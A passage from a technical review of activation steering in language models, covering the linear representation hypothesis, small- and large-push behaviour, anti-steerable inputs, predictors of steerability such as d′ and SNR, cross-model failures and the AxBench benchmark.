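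Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point in the same direction, g. Then the sign of λ·g shows whether the model assigns a higher probability to the female or the male word in any such pair.

Adding a vector w to λ changes these log-odds by w·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so w needs a positive dot product with g. To leave other concepts unchanged, w must also be perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. The best reading direction for gender usually isn't perpendicular to all of these. If the reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for capitalisation, adding (1, 0) also shifts capitalisation by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) shifts gender by 0.8 and leaves capitalisation unchanged.

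Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. For 26 of them, the differences lined up with a common direction better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" against "king".

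They also reported that the directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular when they measured angles in a way that accounts for correlations between word vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the angles are weak evidence. The intervention experiment is better evidence because it could have failed by changing the wrong words.

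Several papers have tried to restate the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that word or sentence pairs don't suit every feature. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has no natural opposite. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) bases steering on the more modest claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

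The reading claim fails for a concept if the differences between its paired words point in unrelated directions, as they did for pairs naming a thing and its part. The causing claim fails if the concept can be read accurately from a direction but adding that direction has no effect, or if every vector that changes the concept also changes concepts independent of it.

### What a small push does

The argument so far covers only the last step, where logits are linear in the activation. Engineers usually steer in the middle of the model, before many nonlinear layers. But a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so adding a small vector there should still change the logits roughly in proportion to the vector's size.

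Let F(h) be the logits that the later layers compute from an activation h. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes of F at h, with an entry for how fast each logit changes as each number in h changes. Taylor's theorem gives

F(h + αv) = F(h) + αJv + terms in α² and higher powers

For small α, the higher-order terms are negligible and the logits change by about αJv. J accounts for both the direct effect of the vector, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and the effect of the changes it causes in the later layers' outputs.

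Under this approximation, for a given prompt, doubling α doubles the change in the logits, reversing the sign of α reverses the change, and the effects of two vectors add up. Because J depends on h, the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt, none on another and the opposite effect on a third.

The second prediction helps identify when the added vector is no longer small. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test, sycophancy fell whether they added or subtracted the vector. A linear change in the logits can't lower the log-odds of the same answer in both directions, so the nonlinear terms, or the conversion from logits to probabilities, must have affected the result on at least some questions. A direct test of the linear approximation would measure the logits at several very small values of α. If the change per unit of α didn't approach a constant as α shrank, the approximation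 would be useless in practice.

### When a difference in means is the best direction

Pham and colleagues note that the difference in means is the best linear direction for separating two groups of activations if their spread is the same in every direction. Otherwise the best direction is S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means and S is the within-group covariance matrix. For example, if the difference in means is (3, 4) and the variances along the two axes are 9 and 1, with no covariance, the best direction is (0.33, 4). This lies almost entirely along the second axis because the groups overlap heavily along the first. Pham and colleagues also prove that a stabilised version of this direction stays close to the difference in means if the spread is not too uneven.

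That result is about reading information from the activation, and the small-push approximation gives a different answer for which vector best changes the output. Let m be the logit difference to be raised, and let g now be its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to the activation. A push αv changes m by about αg·v, which is largest for a given length of v when v is parallel to g. The difference in means is therefore the best choice only if it points along g, and equal spread within the groups doesn't ensure that.

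*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this distinction to models that control robots. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on activations, supplies a reading direction. Adding that direction changes the probe's output, but the direction was chosen without regard to how the rest of the model turns activations into movements. The paper therefore multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the part of the model that produces actions.

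Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified language model, adding a difference in means always raises the average probability of the target concept's words. They do not prove that this vector is optimal among vectors of the same length. One could test this in a real model by comparing its effect on new prompts with that of the average gradient, scaled to the same small length. If the gradient had a clearly larger effect, the difference in means would not be optimal in that model.

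### Why large pushes behave differently

As α grows, the later layers stop responding in proportion to it, because attention may shift to other tokens and feed-forward units may switch on or off. Even if the logits kept changing linearly, the probabilities would not, because they have to sum to 1.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study this second effect on its own. Their simplified model has no attention or normalisation, has learned its training data perfectly, and treats each concept as a separate set of words. In this model, steering multiplies each word's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results to sum to 1. M is the word's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. The table gives an invented example with a mathematics vector and three words whose values of M are 2, 1 and 0.

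| α | "Pythagorean" (M = 2) | "algebra" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | Both mathematical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 31% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

As α increases, the total probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "algebra" rises and then falls as "Pythagorean" takes a larger share. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words have such a peak, and that words outside the target concept peak at a lower α than words in it. Between these peaks there can be a useful range of α where the concept is likely but several words are still plausible.

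They also derive that cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises in proportion to α² for small α. There is no linear term because the perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. So halving a small α halves the effect on the logits but cuts the rise in cross-entropy to a quarter. This favours gentle steering when a small effect is enough.

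Tests on eleven real models mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of individual words peaked, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0. The share of outputs that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation marks dominated the output. A vector that lowered cross-entropy on a broad sample of text would contradict the theory or show that the model was not perfectly trained.

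### How normalisation drowns out the prompt

In a real model, normalisation limits what a very large push can do. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, a common version divides an activation by its length and multiplies it by a constant:

LN(h + αv) = √n · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

where n is the number of entries in the activation. As α grows, h makes up less and less of the sum, and the result approaches √n · v/‖v‖, which does not depend on h at all.

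Later layers can't restore the lost information. Each one reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its update stays below a fixed size however large α is, while the added vector αv grows with α. After the last layer, the stream is αv plus a bounded remainder, and when α is large the final normalisation shrinks that remainder to almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the logits approach those the model would compute from v alone.

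At α = 200, the most likely next words for a depression vector included "sadness" and "despair", and those for a medical vector included "cardiovascular" and "clinical". Cross-entropy levelled off at large strengths, as expected if the model's output no longer depends on its input.

The proof assumes that the vector is added at every token. Turner and colleagues added their very long anger vector only at the opening tokens, so the later tokens kept their own activations and the text stayed readable. If a model steered at every token still gave different predictions for different prompts, however large α became, the proof would not apply to it.

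### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two. Let r be the length of the activation, s a steering vector of length 1, and c the cosine of the angle between them. Adding αs changes the cosine to

(rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

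where the denominator is the new length. A single α therefore sets both quantities at once, and the result depends on each token's starting length and angle.

Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether an activation's direction or its length encodes these concepts. Probes given only the direction were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

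However, the activation's length did affect the quality of the text. One method rotated each activation until its cosine with s was 0.7, keeping its original length. Making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 20% was the largest increase tested, the best length may be greater. Ordinary addition also lengthens the activation, by 40% if the activation starts perpendicular to s and ends at a cosine of 0.7.

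Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. Normalisation makes this doubtful. The next layer receives a copy scaled to a standard length, so its input is the same whatever the activation's original length. Length can only make a difference afterwards, when later layers add their updates to the stream and change the direction of a longer stream less. Perhaps those updates do harm because the layers compute them from unusual activations.

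Length also mattered less when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token; restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. All of these experiments steered one layer, three quarters of the way up the model. The account would need revising if a concept could be read from length alone, or if changing the length at a fixed angle had no effect on fluency at other layers.

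### Steering as a shift in belief

Examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain both methods with Bayes' rule, which adds the log-odds of a hypothesis before any evidence to the weight of the evidence. On their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence that the model should adopt, say, a narcissistic persona, while steering changes the starting odds:

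log-odds = b + aα + γN^(1−ρ)

Here N is the number of examples, b the starting log-odds, a the effect of one unit of steering, and γ the weight of the evidence. The exponent ρ makes each further example count for less.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples, because √16 cancels the −4. This threshold falls to 4 examples at α = 1 and rises to 36 at α = −1. Near the threshold, a slight change in the steering or the prompt can produce a large change in behaviour.

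Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the four constants to averages from Llama 3.1 8B. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took to reach the threshold, with a correlation of 0.97. It was inaccurate at large strengths. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

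This is impressive accuracy for such a simple formula, but it doesn't show that models hold beliefs, because the small-push approximation also makes log-odds linear in α. The Bayesian account adds the claim that one unit of steering has the same effect whatever the prompt contains, meaning that the relevant part of Jv is constant. The good fit supports this claim for averages over many questions, but anti-steerable inputs, on which a vector pushes the wrong way, contradict it for individual prompts. A value of a that changed steadily as the prompt grew longer would also contradict it.

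### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a line. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced and in order, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point that is still closest to Thursday and is 1.76 times as far from the centre as the circle itself. Moving from any day to the next takes a rotation. Averaging the steps between consecutive days doesn't help, because they sum to zero around the full circle.

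Categories pose a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues represent a set of categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Three categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, which takes two dimensions. The direction from bird to fish differs from the direction from mammal to fish, so a single vector for "fish" against everything else is a compromise between them. Park and colleagues estimated representations of more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, but the critique that doubts their perpendicular directions also reports polytopes where none should exist.

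The number of dimensions also limits how independently concepts can be steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so steering one must affect another. The same applies to any model with more concepts than dimensions. The interference may be slight if the directions are nearly perpendicular, but some must remain.

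One sign that a concept has several dimensions would be that the best steering vectors for different starting points differ, and each works better than their average on inputs from its own starting point. If one vector worked equally well from every starting point, the extra dimensions would not matter for steering.

### Curved structure

Moving activations in a straight line can also take them outside the region where they normally lie, if that region is curved. Curveball steering tries to follow the curve. It describes each activation by coordinates that include products of its entries, adds a difference in means in those coordinates, and approximately converts the result back to an activation. It then restores the part of the original activation that the coordinates left out.

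Raval and colleagues placed two groups of artificial data points on a sphere and varied its curvature. Straight and curved steering performed similarly when the surface was nearly flat. When it was strongly curved, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, while curved steering kept them about three times closer to it.

Results for two small language models were mixed. The first four rows of the table show the change in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the last four show the change in a judge's score out of 100.

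| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
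| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five. Its largest win was on corrigibility in Phi-3.5-mini, where the straight vector hardly worked. That gap may be due more to the chosen layer or strength than to curvature.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They argue that ratios far from 1 rule out a flat space. But the two distances are on different scales, so a decoder that tripled every length would give a ratio of 3 even if the space were flat. It would be more convincing if steering along a curve beat a well-tuned straight vector on new prompts, with the largest gains for the concepts that an independent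 test showed to be most curved.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when a vector works, it may not be the model's own direction for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and for small pushes, v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors steer equally well, and no test of the output can pick out the true one.

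The proof doesn't show that a suitable v₀ exists. J differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be a direction that the model ignores on every prompt. Such directions may be much rarer than directions ignored on a single prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The average difference in trait scores was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But the perpendicular vectors did change the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved them by another 40.9. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the mechanism in the proof. It supports the weaker conclusion that vectors can produce similar scores on the target trait and still have quite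 different effects on the rest of the output.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides further evidence for this weaker conclusion. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall. Showing that two vectors are interchangeable would require nearly identical logits on a wide range of prompts. Similar trait scores with different side effects would show only that the score does not measure much of what steering does.

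## Measurements input by input: how often steering works

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. For example, if one unit of steering raises the logit difference z⁺ − z⁻ by 3.2 on one question and lowers it by 0.8 on another, the average change is +1.2. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure how often these reversals happen.

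### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which contain 1,000 model-written questions about a single trait or opinion, such as narcissism or a willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to compute a difference in means at the answer letter, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, and another 50% to test it. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

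They added the vector at the last token of the prompt at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged z⁺ − z⁻ over the test questions at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of that line is the dataset's steerability, in logits per unit of α. For example, if the only strengths were −1, 0 and 1 and the averages were −0.5, 1.0 and 1.9, the slope would be (1.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.2.

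A question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to that question alone, and the dataset's steerability is the mean of these slopes. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset included questions with negative steerability, called anti-steerable, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the questions. In datasets with a high median, such as one of the corrigibility datasets, most questions clustered around the median. In datasets with a low median, such as myopic reward, the questions often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Some behaviours had a median so close to zero that Tan and colleagues call them unsteerable, and steering at a different layer didn't make them steerable.

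### What the sign of a change can show

This design is well suited to detecting reversals. The researcher runs the same question with and without the vector and reads the logits directly, so any change is due to steering. In free text, two sampled answers to one prompt differ even without steering, so it takes many samples to tell whether the vector helped or hurt on that prompt.

However, a question counts as anti-steerable whether its logit difference falls by 0.01 or by 5. A vector with no systematic effect would raise the difference on about half the questions and lower it on the other half, so an anti-steerable share near 50% may just mean that the vector doesn't work for that behaviour. A fall also doesn't always matter for the answer. If the logit difference drops from 5 to 4, the matching answer still has a probability of 98%.

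The definition of an anti-steerable input also varies. Some later work counts an input if adding the vector at α = 1 lowers its logit difference. Suppose a question has logit differences of −1, 2 and 1 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. Its slope is +1, so Tan and colleagues would not count it, but the later work would, because adding the vector lowers the difference from 2 to 1. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for prompts whose logit difference barely changed at ordinary strengths, which were roughly one quarter of the total. A strength of 8 changed the difference for nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

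More seriously, most of these measurements concern a single token, the answer letter. Tan and colleagues defend the format because the two letters had the highest logits of all tokens, and because when a model begins its answer with a letter, the text after it usually agrees with that option. But Panickssery and colleagues, and also Raj, found mismatches between multiple choice and free text, so this can't be taken for granted. The share of anti-steerable inputs could be higher or lower in free text than in multiple choice. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does study individual prompts in free text, predicting from the first few tokens whether steering will succeed.

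### The pull of the answer letter

Some of the reversals come from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues found that how easily a question could be steered depended partly on which letter marked the matching answer, or on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". They call this steerability bias. In one corrigibility dataset, steering worked better towards "B", and in a self-awareness dataset it worked better towards "A". Steering towards "Yes" was easier than towards "No" in most datasets.

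A bias toward one answer letter can produce two clusters of slopes. Suppose each unit of steering raises the logit of the matching answer by 1 relative to the other answer, and also raises "B" by 1.5 relative to "A" on every question. The slope is then 2.5 when the matching answer is "B" and −0.5 when it is "A". If each letter is the matching answer half the time, the average slope is 1.0, but half the questions are anti-steerable.

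Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had made both letters equally common among the matching answers in the training data. Balancing the letters keeps the average difference between them out of the vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the later layers respond equally to the vector for both letters. Correcting the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help either, because that preference affects the logits before steering, while the bias affects how much steering changes them.

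The answer's letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. The share of reversals in these datasets therefore partly reflects the multiple-choice format, so applying the figures to conversation is risky.

### Changed prompts

A vector is more useful if it still works when the system prompt or the user's message changes. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". In some tests the system prompt encouraged the behaviour while the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

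Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability with and without the change in prompt was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means the datasets rank in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt therefore mostly steered well under the new ones, although the effects were smaller on average, especially in Qwen.

Steering vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that transferred. It is still inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

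The two models also agreed fairly well on which datasets were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompt and 0.586 under changed prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The models agreed less on how much steerability varied between the questions in a dataset (a correlation of 0.465), so a behaviour's reliability in one model only roughly predicts its reliability in another.

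### Seven kinds of training prompt

Steering vectors may be unreliable because of their training prompts, in which case better prompts would help. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 36 datasets of the same kind, using Llama 2 7B Chat with 250 training and 500 test questions for each. It compared seven types of training prompt, covering every way to use one or more of three elements: the answer letter at the end, an instruction at the start for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples.

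All seven prompt types raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of test questions moved the wrong way. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. In Braun's thesis, which extends this work, the six most steerable datasets had an average effect of 2.12 to 3.15 logits, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, about half the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

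Even a vector that adds more than two logits on average can fail on a tenth or more of the questions. These failures matter more in practice than a 50% failure rate for a vector that plainly doesn't work, because the first vector's good average would lead people to use it.

The cosines between the seven vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. In the thesis, how well the vectors steered each dataset correlated above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and results for vectors from the five-example prompts correlated negatively with those for many of the others. This suggests that a question may be anti-steerable with one vector for a behaviour but respond to another.

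All the test questions used the standard format without instructions or examples, which may have favoured the vectors trained on that format. More recent evidence suggests the source of the activations does matter. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), vectors from the last token of the prompt steered best on average, and vectors from the answer alone were among the weakest. But Robertson and colleagues found the opposite, so it isn't settled which source works best.

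### Agreement among the training differences

Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects, and fewer questions were anti-steerable, on datasets whose training differences agreed more closely. For each question i, the difference dᵢ is the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the opposing one. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and agreement is the average cosine between dᵢ and v.

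In the film-review example, the differences (1, 6) and (5, 2) have cosines of 0.89 and 0.85 with v = (3, 4), so the agreement is 0.87. If the reviews are paired the other way round, both differences are exactly (3, 4) and the agreement is 1, even though v is the same. Agreement is therefore meaningful only if the two texts in each pair belong together, like two answers to the same question.

Differences that disagree also cancel when averaged, which leaves a short vector. Braun's thesis measures this with the ratio

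(average of ‖dᵢ‖) / ‖v‖

which is never below 1. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the average cosine is 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 and 0.25. So even in the best datasets, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

To see why agreement might predict success, suppose dᵢ roughly indicates the push that would favour the matching answer on question i. The vector helps on that question if it has a positive component along dᵢ. This is likely to hold for new questions too when the differences agree, but when they are scattered, the average points the wrong way for some questions. But the two-answer comparison is only a rough guide to the best push, because it measures how the activations differ once the letter is in the text, while steering has to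 change which letter comes next.

Results in the thesis show that agreement alone doesn't make a vector reliable. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were usually enough to produce a vector whose cosine similarity with the full-data vector was above 0.95. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Every positive prompt shared one instruction and every negative prompt shared another, so the agreement may have come partly from the instructions themselves. Collecting more data is also unlikely to help much, because with the standard prompts, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most datasets.

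### The discriminability index d′

Agreement compares pairs. The discriminability index, d′, instead measures how far apart the two groups of training activations lie along the steering direction, in units of their spread. Project every activation onto that direction, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the groups' mean positions and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. Then

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

For example, if the positive activations lie at 3 and 5 and the negative ones at 0 and 2, the means are 4 and 1, both variances are 1, and d′ = 3. Adding the difference in means moves the negative activations to 3 and 5, both above 2.5, the midpoint between the original means. If the positive activations instead lie at 1 and 7 and the negative ones at −2 and 4, the means are the same, but both variances are 9, so d′ = 1. The same shift of 3 moves the activation at −2 only to 1, still below the midpoint, and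 the one at 4 was already above it before the shift.

If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, about 7% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint at d′ = 3, and about 31% at d′ = 1. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the thesis, the rank correlations between d′ and both outcomes were statistically significant across the 36 datasets, and three other measures of separation were closely related to d′.

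A low d′ can explain why adding v has too little effect, but it doesn't directly explain why adding v sometimes has the opposite effect. Adding v moves every activation the same distance in the positive direction, so if the logit difference falls, the later layers must have responded in the opposite way. A low d′ may be a sign that position along this line represents different things in different questions.

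Braun also used two standard classifiers to look for directions that separate the groups better. In a less steerable dataset, the groups did not overlap at all along one direction and overlapped only slightly along the other. This is weak evidence that the model represents such behaviours cleanly, because Braun fitted the classifiers to the same 1,000 activations used to measure the overlap. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

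### The same predictors in newer models

Braun's results come from one model released in 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer ones. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personas, 7 safety and 5 truthfulness. Half of each dataset supplied the steering vector and the other half the test questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

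SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive group + total variance of the negative group)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all entries in the activation, whereas d′ includes only the spread along v. If activations had just one entry, the SNR would equal d′²/2. The table shows how SNR and agreement each correlate with steerability, which Bhattarai and Alhanai define as Tan and colleagues do. Each observation is one combination of dataset and layer. The middle column shows these correlations after removing average differences between layers.

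| Model | SNR | SNR, controlling for layer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Across all six models, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. These correlations are strong, but neighbouring layers give similar results, so there are far fewer independent observations than combinations. The correlation also persisted after controlling for dataset, so such measures might be useful for choosing a layer, as Robertson and colleagues propose for agreement.

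Part of the correlation may come from how steerability and SNR are defined. Steerability is the effect per unit of α, and one unit of α adds the whole vector v, so a longer vector gives a larger push. The length of v is also in the numerator of SNR. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets, the full ratio was a better predictor than either part alone in every model except Qwen 3 4B. Length is also less likely to explain the link that Braun found with the share of anti-steerable questions, because lengthening a small push doesn't change the sign of its effect.

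To investigate why SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus random other features. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. They suggest that steering works to the extent that the difference in means recovers the model's own direction for the concept. But they varied the gap between the two groups along the true direction, and a larger gap almost inevitably raises both the SNR and the accuracy of the vector. The artificial data also assume that one true direction exists, in which case computing the vector from more examples would eventually recover it. But Braun's vectors had largely settled by 150 pairs, and many of them still steered badly.

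Another kind of predictor checks whether the concept is already in a form that the model can output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers to logits with the model's final conversion step, and measures how often the correct next token ranks first. Over 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77, but typically changed probabilities by less than 0.01 for concepts with an accuracy below 0.05, such as whether a number is odd or even.

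Accuracies measured on Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88. But the method uses single-token answers, so it would be hard to apply to a trait like sycophancy, which has no single correct next token. It also predicted poorly across five sets of prompts that differed in format and number of answers, where the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

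### Methods that fail on new models

Whether a behaviour is steerable seems to carry over reasonably well between models, but some steering methods don't. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had tested the methods on only a few models.

Two of the methods use a vector in place of worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, on prompts with ten examples. The user adds it to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. The other method takes the whole activation from a prompt with five examples and substitutes it for the activation at the same layer. Da Silva and colleagues call this a task vector, but that term also refers to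 a difference between models' weights, so the table calls it a substituted activation.

The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the method reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
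| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Substituted activation | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Poor tuning caused much of the failure at default settings. Searching over the number of heads and the steering strength raised the share of near-complete successes from 20% to 52%. These are best-case figures, using the best layer and settings for each combination, and half the combinations still fell short or only just passed.

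The remaining method, DoLa, compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It adds no vector. On a truthfulness test, it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, the family it was developed on, and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not improve in any of the other eight models, and it fell from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B.

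These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that different models ranked behaviours in a similar order. Da Silva and colleagues instead tested whether a method reached a certain accuracy, and they did not include difference-in-means vectors. Both groups computed new vectors for each model, so neither result shows whether a vector made for one model would work in another.

It is unclear why some models respond and others don't. With function vectors, models further trained to follow instructions did better on average than their base versions, but with substituted activations they did worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern that explained the failures.

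## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is useful in practice only if it does something better than prompting or fine-tuning. Most early papers compared a few methods on small tasks, so they couldn't show whether it does. Two benchmarks, AxBench and SteerScope, have since compared many methods on hundreds of concepts.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It measures how well a method inserts a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. They took 500 concepts per layer from published labels of sparse-autoencoder features, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

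For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short prompt calling for the concept, and the researchers put it before each instruction.

GPT-4o-mini graded every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

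score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

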